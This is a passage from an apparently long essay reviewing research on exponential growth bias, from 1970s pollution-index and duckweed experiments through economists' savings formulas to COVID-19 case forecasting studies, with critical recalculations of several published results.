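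People underestimated the growth there too, and extra observations again made their forecasts worse. Wagenaar and Timmers mention in their 1978 paper that they had already seen forecasts get worse with more data points when the growth was not presented in numbers. The effect is therefore unlikely to be only a quirk of reading tables. It also suggests that the pond's owner might judge the plant's growth better by visiting once a week than by looking every morning.

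### Inflation in Canada and Israel

If people misjudge exponential growth because they rarely encounter it, people who experience it regularly should do better. Gideon Keren tested this in *Cultural Differences in the Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1983) by comparing people in Canada and Israel. Around 1980, prices in Israel were more than doubling every year, while Canadian inflation was roughly 10 per cent. Keren told participants the rate of inflation and asked them to estimate the future price of a product.

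Both groups underestimated, but the Israelis did so significantly less. Keren found the same in a further experiment after Israel had replaced its pound with the shekel. One shekel was worth ten pounds, so every price lost a zero. The Israelis' advantage therefore probably didn't depend on the size of current prices, although people would still have remembered the old ones.

Canadians and Israelis differ in many ways besides inflation, and Keren could not randomly assign people to countries. Still, the result fits badly with the idea that the error is fixed by evolution. Experience seems to reduce the error, though several years of watching prices double did not eliminate it.

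Keren's task also differs from the pollution index in that participants knew the growth rate. This made the problem one of calculation, and nobody could object that the numbers might have come from some other curve. Researchers still disagreed about how people arrive at their estimates, and in *Perception of inflation: Polynomial not exponential* (1984), Jones again argued for the polynomial account.

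### The case against the 1975 study

Nearly half a century after the pollution index study, the legal scholar Hanjo Hamann reviewed it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the study "seriously flawed" and points out that researchers cite it more and more. Hamann concludes that experienced and well-meaning researchers also underestimate exponential growth, and that later researchers should have read the study critically and corrected its errors instead of passing them on for decades. Teichman and Zamir's summary of the 90 per cent result, published in the same year, doesn't warn readers that the study is flawed.

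Hamann's title allows that a flawed study may still have reached a true conclusion. Whether this one did depends partly on how certain the "correct" answer is, and the five published figures are enough to check that.

Rounding makes some difference, because participants who saw only whole numbers could not recover the exact growth factor of 2.718. Someone who noticed that 148 is about 2.69 times 55 and applied that ratio five times would get roughly 20,900. The average ratio over the whole series gives about 19,400, and the ratio of 20 to 7 gives about 28,200. All of these count as good answers. Only the first ratio, 7 to 3, gives a poor forecast, about 10,200, which is less than half of the correct 22,026.

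Miscounting the years matters more. Each step multiplies the answer by 2.7, so a person who makes no other mistake but takes four steps instead of five would answer 8,103 and be counted among the 90 per cent who were below half the correct value. Wagenaar and Timmers themselves mention that someone might give the third future value, here 2,981, when asked for the fifth.

In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers asked some students for the value after "another" five years, following five yearly observations. That wording calls for five steps and an answer of 22,026, as in the 1977 paper. But they calculated with four steps, the number of gaps between five observations, and so used about 8,100 as the correct value. The students' answers, around 440, were far too low either way, but the difference changes the size of their error by a factor of 2.7.

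The most serious flaw is that five numbers do not determine a curve. The simplest polynomial that passes through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 fits the data exactly, and extending it to the fifth year after the last figure gives 4,353, about a fifth of the exponential answer. The experimenters would have counted a participant who gave that answer among the gross underestimates. The exponential is the more natural reading, because one growth factor fits the whole series while the polynomial needs five coefficients. But preferring a simpler rule does not make its answer correct, and a pollution index does not have to grow exponentially.

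These difficulties weaken the first half of the main result much more than the second. Missing one step, or fitting a polynomial perfectly to the series, is enough to put an answer below half the correct value. Such errors are much less likely to put it below a tenth, which means under about 2,200. That is half of what the polynomial gives and less than an exponential forecaster would get after missing two steps. If two-thirds of the participants really were below a tenth, most of them underestimated the growth on any reasonable reading of the series. That makes the two-thirds figure the better one to quote if only one number from the study is used.

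The time limits and instructions in the follow-ups also narrow what the research can show. Hardly anyone can multiply 148 by 2.7 five times in their head in 20 or 30 seconds, and the 1977 participants were told not to try. The experiments measured quick impressions, so they are reasonable evidence of how a reader reacts to a table in a newspaper, but little evidence of how an analyst with a spreadsheet would judge the same figures.

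### What remains without it

Without the 1975 data, we would lose the values of 0.20 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs, and the claim that people apply the same factor year after year. The gain from falling series would also lose its original baseline, because Timmers and Wagenaar gave the students in their number experiment only falling series and took the figures for rising ones from the 1975 study.

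The gain from falling series would probably remain. In the 1978 experiment, students who saw five rising figures had a β of about 0.07, even lower than the 0.20 of 1975, so falling series still do much better. The comparison is rough, since the students came from different universities and had different amounts of time. The graph experiment doesn't depend on a comparison with another study, because every picture showed the two kinds of curve side by side.

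The evidence for the bias does not depend on the 1975 data either. The Leiden students underestimated rising series in a separate experiment, and people made the same error when they judged duckweed instead of numbers. Wagenaar co-wrote all of these studies, so they could share a mistake in method. Keren's study is less likely to share it, since it came from a different researcher, used a stated rate and drew participants from two countries. Much later, Levy and Tasoff found the bias in questions about savings, and Ciccione and colleagues found it in noisy graphs. The pandemic studies that cite the 1975 paper also collected their own data.

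An independent experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth* also supports the idea that presentation matters. One group was told the growth rate and another the doubling time, and the bias was much smaller in the second group, probably because people given a doubling time can simply count the doublings. Someone who hears that a quantity doubles every ten years can work out that it will grow eightfold in thirty, while someone who hears "7 per cent a year" has to compound the rate thirty times or know Bartlett's shortcut.

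## How large the bias is and whether it is really linear

When economists took up exponential growth bias, they moved the experiments from pollution and duckweed to savings and loans, and mostly gave people calculation problems. They also wanted to measure each person's bias with a single number, so that they could compare people and include the bias in models of household saving. They have two main formulas for this, and the meaning of "linear" depends on which one they use.

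### Two formulas

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, brought the bias into economics with a formula that shrinks the exponent. Money that earns interest at a rate *i* for *t* years grows by a factor of (1 + *i*)^*t*. A biased person instead expects

(1 + *i*)^((1 − θ)*t*)

where θ is the size of the bias and 0 means none. This is the 1975 formula with its α fixed at 1 and its β equal to 1 − θ. In effect, the biased person counts too few years. Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2017), in *Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias*, give Stango and Zinman's median estimate of θ as 0.2, which turns 30 years of growth into 24. The 1975 data imply a θ of about 0.8 for tables of numbers, so people seem to do much better with interest rates than with the pollution index.

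Levy and Tasoff mix compound and simple interest instead:

(1 + α*i*)^*t* + (1 − α)*it*

Their α measures accuracy and is unrelated to the α of 1975. An α of 1 gives the correct answer, and an α of 0 gives 1 + *it*, which is exactly linear. For values in between, they suggest imagining a saver who leaves a fraction α of the interest in the account and keeps the rest under the mattress, where it earns nothing.

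The table shows how many times larger each person expects a sum to become at 7 per cent a year.

| Years | Correct | θ = 0.2 | α = 0.6 | Fully linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 57.9 | 25.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |

A person with an α of 0.6 is less accurate than that value may sound. Over 30 years of growth, their estimate is only about a quarter of the way from the linear answer to the correct one. Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* describes Levy and Tasoff's formula as a plain weighted average of the two answers, but that is a different formula. It would give 5.8-fold growth, while Levy and Tasoff's gives 4.3-fold.

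People can underestimate exponential growth without thinking linearly. If they shrink the exponent, they still expect exponential growth, only slower. Someone with a θ of 0.2 thinks that money at 7 per cent doubles every 12.8 years, when it doubles every 10.2. The same is true in Levy and Tasoff's formula for anyone with an α above 0, while an α of 0 gives a straight line. Over a long enough period the compound part becomes much larger than the rest, so a person with an α of 0.6 ends up expecting growth of 4.2 per cent a year.

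A single low answer isn't enough to determine whether someone is ignoring compounding or underestimating it. Suppose someone expects money at 7 per cent to grow 3.1-fold in 30 years. She could get that answer by adding the same amount every year or by compounding too slowly, with a θ of 0.44. Her answer for 60 years would distinguish the two methods, because adding gives 5.2-fold growth and compounding with that θ gives 9.6-fold.

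Levy and Tasoff prefer their own formula partly because it better fits the answers to questions on which the two formulas differ. If $100 earns 4 per cent for one year, a θ of 0.2 implies an answer of about $103.20, but most of their participants correctly answered $104. The formulas also differ when a sum shrinks. If $100 loses 10 per cent a year for five years, $59 remains, but a linear thinker expects $50 and someone with a θ of 0.2 expects $66. On questions of this kind, twice as many participants answered too low as too high, which favours Levy and Tasoff's formula.

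Timmers and Wagenaar's students made the opposite error on decreasing series. The most likely reason is that the task was different. People who know the rate can repeatedly apply it to the original sum, which gives a straight line, while those who have only a series of figures must first infer the rate, which they seem to underestimate.

### How many people are exactly linear

Levy and Tasoff recruited 569 people from a panel designed to represent the United States. In a typical question, $100 grew by 10 per cent in each of 20 periods, and participants gave the final value. The correct answer is $673 and the linear one is $300. Participants had a week to answer at home with any help they liked, and earned up to 80 cents a question for accuracy. Levy and Tasoff found the α that best fitted each person's answers to ten questions.

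| Group | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Exactly linear (α = 0) | 33% |
| Too low, but not fully linear | about 52% |
| Accurate | 4% |
| Too high | 11% |

The overall split of 85 per cent too low and 11 per cent too high comes from Stango and Zinman's *Behavioral Biases Are Temporally Stable*. The 52 per cent is what remains after subtracting the linear group. Levy and Tasoff write in their introduction that 96 per cent of people underestimated compound growth, which cannot be true if 11 per cent overestimated it. They may have counted everyone who was inaccurate, since 85 and 11 add up to 96.

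The median α was 0.53. A person with that α would expect money earning 7 per cent a year to grow about fourfold in 30 years, roughly half the true amount. The bias is common and large, but the biggest group compounds to some extent. A third of Americans fit the popular description of linear thinking.

Even the people in that third were not all consistent. Levy and Tasoff gave everyone a second set of questions, and of the 126 people in the control group who had been exactly linear on the first set, 78 were exactly linear again. Exactly linear answers were also rarer on more complicated problems. They made up 33 per cent of answers about a sum growing at a steady rate, 17 per cent when the rate alternated between two values and 9 per cent when the money was in two accounts with different rates. This suggests that many people calculate simple interest when a question makes that easy. On harder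 questions, they may try the same method and make mistakes, or they may just guess.

Stango and Zinman asked another American panel a much easier question. They asked how much $200 would become after two years at 10 per cent. The correct answer is $242, and 44 per cent gave it. Another 29 per cent answered $240, which is the total with simple interest. Most of the other low answers included less than two years of simple interest, and the most common of these was $220. The share of linear answers was therefore around three in ten in two quite different tests.

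McKenzie and Liersch (2011) found a larger share in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*. Most of their participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, so they grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. However, the participants were mostly undergraduates, and they were judging an account with regular deposits, for which "linear" can mean more than one thing.

McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019) asked 77 people in Dublin a similar question in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*. Someone who saves €1,000 a year at 5 per cent has €126,840 after 40 years. Simple interest on every deposit would give €81,000. The median answer was about a third of the correct amount, or roughly €43,000, which is only slightly more than the €40,000 deposited. If the balance rose to that amount in a straight line, the saver would be earning almost no interest. This is a much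 bigger mistake than forgetting that interest earns interest, and part of it is a failure to add up the deposits.

The same people did better with a single deposit of €1,000. Their median answer for five years was €1,250, which is exactly the linear answer. For 20 years it was 84 per cent of the correct €2,653. McGowan and colleagues call this linear too, but the linear answer is €2,000, or 75 per cent of the correct amount. The figure of 84 per cent fits the linear answer for 15 years. If the published median is right, the typical person allowed for some compounding over 20 years.

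### How wording and complexity change the result

Schonger and Sele ran their comparison of growth rates with doubling times in March 2020, on 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering. Participants read that 974 people in a country had a disease and had to estimate, without a calculator, how many would have it 30 days later, once for slow growth and once for fast. They also estimated how many infections the country could avoid by slowing the growth from the higher rate to the lower one.

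| Question | Correct answer | Linear answer | Median, given the rate | Median, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 3,604 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 8,571 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 4,967 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

The linear column applies the daily rate to the original 974 cases every day. The median answer was higher than the linear figure in every row, even for people who saw growth rates. At 26 per cent a day, the typical participant was therefore not thinking linearly but still underestimated the epidemic by a factor of more than 60.

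These medians also show that a bias measured on one question doesn't carry over to another. The median answer at 9 per cent a day corresponds to an α of about 0.5 or a θ of about 0.37, and the median at 26 per cent a day corresponds to about 0.3 or 0.61. By either measure, the same group looks much more biased when growth is faster, so an α measured with savings accounts is a poor predictor of how someone would judge an epidemic or a fast-moving technology.

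The typical student who saw doubling times slightly overestimated the slower epidemic. On the third question, 94 per cent of those who saw rates and 87 per cent of those who saw doubling times answered too low. Most of them gave a figure smaller than the difference between their own answers for fast and slow growth. People may therefore misjudge the value of slowing growth even more than they misjudge the growth itself.

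Linear thinking can also make people expect too much. *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) described an asset that starts at 10,000 and has an equal chance in each of 12 periods of gaining 70 per cent or losing 60 per cent. Participants bet on the range in which it would end up. A linear thinker notes that the average change is a gain of 5 per cent, adds this 12 times and expects 16,000. The most popular range, chosen by 43 per cent, contained that figure. But one gain and one loss leave 68 per cent of the money, because 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68. After six gains and six losses, 989 remains. The asset had an 80 per cent chance of ending in the lowest range, below 6,400, but only 6 per cent of people bet on that range.

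Schonger and Sele object to using "linear thinker" as an insult for a different reason. They think it encourages people to believe that all growth is either linear or exponential, when linear approximations predict well in many problems and other curves predict better in some.

### Saving and borrowing

The bias measured by quiz questions is also related to people's finances. Stango and Zinman's 2009 study found that more biased American households borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans, after allowing for many other differences between them. Levy and Tasoff had financial records for 296 of their participants. An α of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 55 per cent more assets, or 90 per cent more when they weighted the sample to match the population.

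Such comparisons can mislead because people with more bias also differ in other ways. Almenberg and Gerdes (2012), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy*, found that Swedish adults with more bias tended to know less about finance in general. Poor knowledge of topics such as inflation or the risk of owning shares in only one company could reduce people's savings even if their grasp of compounding made no difference.

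Goda, Levy and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, therefore controlled for financial literacy, a measure of IQ, income, education and many other factors. People whose bias was one standard deviation greater still had $13,400 less in retirement savings, about a tenth of the average. The bias was almost unrelated to "present bias", the habit of giving extra weight to the present, so it is not just impatience.

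People's answers to a few questions about compound interest correlate with their wealth, but these correlations don't show that the bias causes people to save less. Wealthier people may understand compounding better because they have watched their own investments grow. Statistical controls can't account for every difference between people, and, as Goda and colleagues point out, researchers can't assign biases at random.

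Economic theory also gives no clear prediction of how the bias affects saving. Someone who underestimates growth will think saving is less rewarding than it is, which is a reason to save less. But if she is aiming for a certain sum at retirement, she will think she has to save more to reach it.

Better evidence comes from changes that affect biased people differently than others. *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2011) studied how strictly American authorities enforced a law requiring lenders to disclose interest rates. Borrowers who made larger errors about interest had been paying higher rates than other borrowers, and disclosure narrowed the gap. This suggests that lenders had been profiting from the errors.

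Teaching people about compounding is a more direct test. Königsheim and colleagues summarise a field experiment in rural China by the economist Song, in which financial education that stressed compound interest raised pension contributions by around 40 per cent. This is good evidence that such teaching can change behaviour, although the lessons may also have worked by drawing attention to pensions or explaining why to save.

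### Do people know they are bad at it?

People who know they are bad at compounding can get help. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, tested whether 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California knew how accurate they were. The students could earn up to $25 for accuracy on a question, and they stated in advance how much they would pay for the correct answer. Those who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but the students offered an average of $5.70. By this measure, 86 per cent were overconfident, and the least accurate students tended to be the most overconfident.

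In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) asked 76 business students in Germany how confident they were in their answers. The students had studied compound interest at length in their first year. Without a calculator, they thought on average that they had a 37 per cent chance of being within 10 per cent of the correct answer, but only 8 per cent of their answers were that close. They were overconfident, though they still expected to miss that range more often than not.

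Knowing about the bias does not remove it. Schonger and Sele asked their participants how others had done on the 26 per cent question. Of those who had seen growth rates, 83 per cent said that most people's answers were too low, but 90 per cent had answered too low themselves. Someone who accuses others of linear thinking may therefore be right about the bias in general and still fail to correct their own estimates.

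### Why calculators help less than expected

Cordes and colleagues gave their students the same 14 questions again with a pocket calculator. This made the multiplication easier, but students still had to work out what to multiply. On the simplest questions, such as the future value of one investment, 89 per cent of the answers were now close to correct. On the hardest, which involved regular payments into a savings plan, only 10 per cent were.

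The students offered about €8.30 for the calculator on the simplest questions, where it raised their earnings by almost exactly that much. On the hardest questions they offered about €8.70, although it raised their earnings by only €1.60. Levy and Tasoff's students likewise offered an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet that did not significantly improve their answers.

One question in Levy and Tasoff's national study compared two accounts at the same interest rate, one growing for ten periods and the other for nine. The only difference is one period's interest, which most people can work out, but just 19 per cent answered correctly. The rest presumably did not see that the problem was so simple, and a calculator could not have helped them see it.

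People may also not realise that they need to calculate at all. Königsheim and colleagues offered choices between a payment in one month and a larger one in seven months. Sometimes they gave the later payment as an amount and sometimes only as a monthly interest rate. Anyone who compounds correctly should choose the same way in both cases, but 46 per cent of participants demanded a higher rate when they saw only the rate. A scientific calculator was available throughout, and using it did not reduce the bias. (The estimated size of the bias did fall by half once the researchers allowed for the fact that extra money can matter less to people the more they have.)

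Levy and Tasoff showed people a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate. It had no effect, even though participants could practically read the answers to the simplest questions off it. The people who would have used the graph may already have been using something better, since everyone was free to get help. Only 6 per cent reported using an online calculator. Their average α was 0.84, though they may have been better at such questions to begin with.

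McGowan and colleagues had more success with a calculator designed to correct one mistake. They asked 180 people in Dublin which of two savers would have more at 65, one who started young or one who started later but saved more each month. People favoured the late starter too often. Four minutes of practice with a calculator that showed the cost of delay in euros cut this tendency by more than half, but a version that showed how many years a person could wait had no effect. The euro calculator made people's errors less one-sided but didn't increase the share of correct answers, which was about 76 per cent with or without it. The benefit appeared only among people with degrees.

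A rule of thumb may be more useful than a machine. McGowan and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Eisenstein and Hoch found that experts often estimate growth with the "rule of 72", which is Bartlett's shortcut with 72 in place of 70. When Eisenstein and Hoch taught the rule to people who didn't know it, more of those people answered a savings question correctly. Schonger and Sele also recommend the rule.

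### Whether experts do better

General education seems to make little difference. In Levy and Tasoff's national sample, α was unrelated to education or age. More specific training helps when people have a calculator, but it doesn't make their intuition reliable. When business students in Cordes and colleagues' study had no calculator, their median answer to questions about future values was 54 per cent too low.

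In a 2009 study, Christandl and Fetchenhauer compared how laypeople and experts judge the effects of economic growth. McGowan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that familiarity with compound interest and inflation can reduce the bias, which agrees with Keren's results from Israel. The study's title, *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, shows that the experts also misjudged these effects.

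McGowan and colleagues also tested 39 people, almost all researchers, at an economics and psychology conference. The participants had 30 seconds and no calculator to estimate what €1,000 would become after 30 years at 5 per cent interest. The correct answer is €4,322 and their median was €4,500, so as a group they did not tend to underestimate. They apparently knew that the answer was well above the linear one, but not how far above. A quarter said about €2,500 or less, and €2,500 is what simple interest gives. Another quarter said about €17,000 or more.

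## What the COVID-19 studies found

In the spring of 2020, psychologists and economists began asking people to judge the growth of COVID-19, which Schrittwieser later compared with the growth of AI. Researchers could soon check the answers against real figures, which they could not do with the fictional pollution index.

### Guessing last week's cases

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of five days, from 17 to 21 March. On average, they overestimated the first three days and underestimated the last two, so their guesses grew 45.7 per cent less than the real counts. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line, curving slightly upward.

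Lammers and colleagues conclude that people saw the growth as largely linear. But newspapers had already published these counts, so the study tested what people remembered. The counts were hard to remember because the total more than doubled in two days, from 9,197 on 18 March to 19,367 on 20 March (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022, *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*). Someone who vaguely recalled "ten or fifteen thousand cases" might have given similar numbers for all five days. Those answers would be too high at the start and too low at the end, whatever the person believed about how epidemics grow.

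Conservatives gave flatter answers than liberals. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's early remarks, which emphasized how few cases there were. The study didn't test that explanation, and people who followed the daily counts less closely would also have given flatter answers.

### A warning and a three-day step

In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Everyone then guessed the case counts for 17 to 23 March. The warned group's guesses curved upwards more than the others' did, though still less than the real counts, and this group was also more supportive of social distancing. However, only the warned group learned the doubling time, which is alarming in itself and so may have raised support without improving anyone's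 grasp of compounding.

The third study avoids this problem because everyone received the current count and the three-day doubling time. Participants estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half did so directly, while the other half first estimated four intermediate dates, three days apart, so they could easily double the count at each step. The second group's final estimates were 173 per cent higher, or 2.7 times as high, and its members again supported distancing more.

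A count that doubles every three days doubles five times in fifteen days, which multiplies it by 32. Lammers and colleagues treat the higher estimates as a correction of people's bias. The epidemic was slowing down, so whether those estimates were better forecasts depends on the day participants gave them. The table uses the counts in Fansher and colleagues' paper, with estimates for the days between those counts.

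| Forecast made on | Cases that day | Cases 15 days later | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | 9,197 | 248,000 | 27-fold |
| 20 March | 19,367 | about 307,000 | 16-fold |
| 25 March | 68,211 | about 465,000 | 7-fold |
| 27 March | 96,968 | about 533,000 | 5.5-fold |
| 30 March | 166,000 | about 619,000 | 3.7-fold |

Lammers and colleagues date the third study only to the second half of March. The second study's questions covered cases up to 23 March, so if the studies ran in the order the paper presents them, the third took place on or after that date. From then on, cases grew at most about tenfold in 15 days.

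If the people who estimated in steps had followed the doubling time exactly, they would have predicted 32-fold growth, and the others, whose estimates were 2.7 times lower, would have predicted about 12-fold growth. For any starting date from 20 March on, the "biased" answer of 12 would have been closer to actual growth than the "corrected" answer of 32. The corrected answer would have been clearly closer only for a start around 18 March. Later in the month, the group that used steps could have come closer only by predicting well below 32. With sevenfold actual growth, for example, it would have had to predict less than about 11.5-fold growth to be closer in proportional terms. Doing the arithmetic more accurately therefore probably made this group's forecasts worse.

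The three-day doubling time soon went out of date. In the week to 25 March, cases doubled about every 2.4 days. The following week they took 4.2 days to double, and in the first week of April about seven. Many states were ordering people to stay at home during this time. A participant who supported distancing and expected it to work had a good reason to predict less than 32-fold growth, but that prediction would have counted as a sign of bias in the study. Participants had to both calculate growth and judge whether the rate would persist, and they could not answer the two separately.

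The higher number still has some merit. Anyone deciding whether to support a lockdown needs to know what would happen without one, and 32-fold growth is a better guide to that than the growth that occurred under the restrictions. If participants understood the question this way, the steps did help them.

### Forecasts checked against the real count

In late March 2020, Fansher and colleagues showed Americans five weekly totals of US cases, ending with 96,968 on 27 March, and asked them to forecast the totals three, six and nine days later. They repeated the study with new figures on 7 April. The table compares the average answers with two forecasts calculated from the last two totals participants saw. Each day, one adds the same number of cases and the other multiplies the total by the same factor.

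| Forecast for | Participants | Straight line | Exponential | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From 27 March* | | | | |
| 30 March | 141,000 | 130,000 | 193,000 | 166,000 |
| 2 April | 207,000 | 163,000 | 386,000 | 248,000 |
| 5 April | 270,000 | 197,000 | 769,000 | 341,000 |
| *From 7 April* | | | | |
| 10 April | 476,000 | 483,000 | 533,000 | 506,000 |
| 13 April | 602,000 | 573,000 | 721,000 | 591,000 |
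| 16 April | 752,000 | 662,000 | 976,000 | 678,000 |

In March, participants' forecasts were too low, which Fansher and colleagues call exponential growth bias. But the average participant's forecast for 5 April was only 21 per cent too low, while the exponential forecast was more than twice the real number. In April, participants expected slightly too much growth by the later dates, and the linear forecast for 16 April was almost exactly right. Someone who fully corrected for exponential growth bias would have done worse than the average participant on nearly every date.

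People's answers were mostly above the straight line and below the exponential. They may have extrapolated poorly in a way that happened to suit a slowing epidemic, or they may have sensibly expected it to slow. To separate the two explanations, Fansher and colleagues gave new participants the same figures, labelled as coming from a hypothetical country. The results were similar. Forecasts based on the March figures were too low, and those based on the April figures were too high by the last date. The pattern therefore probably came from the shape of the figures rather than from news about the American epidemic, although people may also expect any epidemic to slow.

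The averages come from a selected group. In the first study, 400 of about 1,200 participants predicted a total lower than the one they had just seen, although a running total cannot fall. Fansher and colleagues excluded them for misunderstanding the task. They also excluded a few people who gave extremely high forecasts.

Banerjee and colleagues used data from earlier in the pandemic and found that people did worse. They showed 334 people from 43 countries three weekly counts from Germany, the United States, France or Spain, without naming the country. Participants predicted the counts for the next two weeks and could earn 25 cents for an answer within 5 per cent of the real count.

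| Stage of the outbreak | Week | Actual (average of the four countries) | Median prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1,540 | 521 |
| Early | 5 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later | 4 | 17,450 | 9,500 |
| Later | 5 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed about 43 per cent of the growth, which corresponds to a θ of roughly 0.4 in Stango and Zinman's formula. Moderate forecasts did badly here because cases rose sharply. Forecasting moderately served Fansher and colleagues' participants well in April, but it would have been dangerous a month earlier.

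Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether people were thinking linearly. They divided the increase people predicted for the fifth week by the increase they predicted for the fourth. A straight line gives a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means the person expects growth to speed up. In the early stage, the ratio was 2.04 for the median prediction and 5.91 for the real data. In the later stage, it was 1.60 for the median prediction and 2.90 for the real data. The predictions were closer to a straight line than to the real path, but people did expect acceleration. This agrees with what Wagenaar and Timmers found in the 1970s.

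Banerjee and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Fetzer and colleagues that used a simpler problem. Each person who catches a fictitious disease infects two others the next day and then stops being contagious. One person is infected on day 1, so three people in total have been infected by day 2. Participants estimated the totals for days 5, 10 and 20, and a linear model fitted the median answers well. The correct total for day 20 is over a million, while a line through the first two days reaches 39.

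The study in 43 countries also casts some doubt on the idea that experience removes the bias. Participants in countries with at least 1,000 cases were more biased than those in countries with fewer than 100, although they had seen more of the epidemic. Banerjee and colleagues propose that people may have grown tired of being careful, but they call their evidence for this merely suggestive. People with a university degree were also more biased than people without one.

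### Experts were too low as well

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to make four predictions about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) reports that the experts were more accurate, even than the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test, but that they too substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would be. Epidemiologists and statisticians should have avoided this error if it came mainly from poor intuition about compounding.

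*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* combined American experts' forecasts from five surveys between 16 March and 4 May. The combined forecasts of US deaths in 2020 ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, below the reported 336,802. But the experts had seen such an outcome as a serious possibility. On 16 March they gave a 45 per cent chance of more than 250,000 deaths, and the reported number fell inside their 90 per cent range in every survey.

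These forecasters understood exponential growth from their work. The year's total depended on lockdowns, when governments lifted them, and later waves, all of which are hard to predict from a three-day doubling time. Forecasts that turn out too low are therefore poor evidence of linear thinking unless the forecaster only had to extend a curve.

### Asking about days instead of cases

Schonger and Sele's (2020) comparison of growth rates and doubling times was half of a larger experiment with 459 students, reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. About half of the students estimated times instead of numbers of cases. They estimated how long it would take to go from the same 974 cases to a million, and how much time the country would gain by slowing the growth.

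| Question | Correct answer | Median, given the rate | Median, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to a million at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to a million at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The median student who saw doubling times got all three right. On the last question, 44 per cent of those who saw rates and 36 per cent of those who saw doubling times underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease. About nine in ten had underestimated it when the question was about cases.

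People apparently approach the question about cases differently from the question about how long an outbreak takes to reach a million. The median answer to the question about cases corresponded to a θ of 0.61, and someone with that θ should expect the fast outbreak to take 77 days to reach a million. A fully linear thinker should expect it to take almost 11 years. The median student said 30 days. Errors do look smaller in days, since at 26 per cent a day an answer that is 60 times too low corresponds to an error of only about 18 days, but a consistent bias would still have been obvious. Timmers and Wagenaar's students had also done better when they predicted a date.

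The choice of numbers made the task easier. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, which takes 974 cases almost exactly to a million, so a student who knew this and saw doubling times needed only to multiply ten by three and ten by eight. The students who saw growth rates had no such shortcut. Their median answers of 30, 90 and 60 days are close to one, three and two months, so many of them may have guessed in months. For the fast outbreak, one month happened to be right.

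Doubling times helped with both kinds of question. At the faster rate, they cut the share of students who underestimated growth from 90 to 67 per cent when the question was about cases, and from 42 to 21 per cent when it was about time. Journalists could help readers understand an outbreak by reporting a doubling time and the date on which hospitals will fill up at that rate.

### Tables, graphs and logarithmic scales

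Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the three weekly counts as numbers or as a graph. Those who saw numbers were significantly less biased, at every age and level of education the researchers examined. Because the assignment was random, the presentation must have caused the difference. People in the 1975 study also did better with numbers.

Fansher and colleagues found the same advantage for tables, but it was small. In March, people who saw a table predicted an average of 281,000 cases for 5 April, and those who saw a graph predicted 263,000, when the real number was 341,000. In April, the table group predicted 718,000 and the graph group 807,000, when the real number was 678,000. The table group was closer both times, so tables did more than push people's answers upwards. Tables may have helped because each weekly count was often a digit longer than the last, and someone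 who keeps adding digits is extrapolating exponentially. In both of these studies, people who saw graphs were slightly more confident despite being less accurate, although the study of a hypothetical country only partly reproduced this.

These graphs had ordinary scales. A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people extend well. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, expected logarithmic graphs to reduce the bias, and people did make more accurate estimates with them. But Romano and colleagues (2020) found that people had more trouble both describing and extending epidemic curves on a logarithmic scale, and an earlier study had found that even professional ecologists read ordinary scales more accurately.

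Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that these studies disagreed because they gave participants different tasks. They showed 95 Lithuanian students a graph of made-up daily case numbers for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on one scale or the other, and asked three questions about the graph and two about what would happen next.

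| Task | Correct, ordinary scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read off Spain's cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods Spain's cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country the Czech outbreak would resemble | 60% | 96% |

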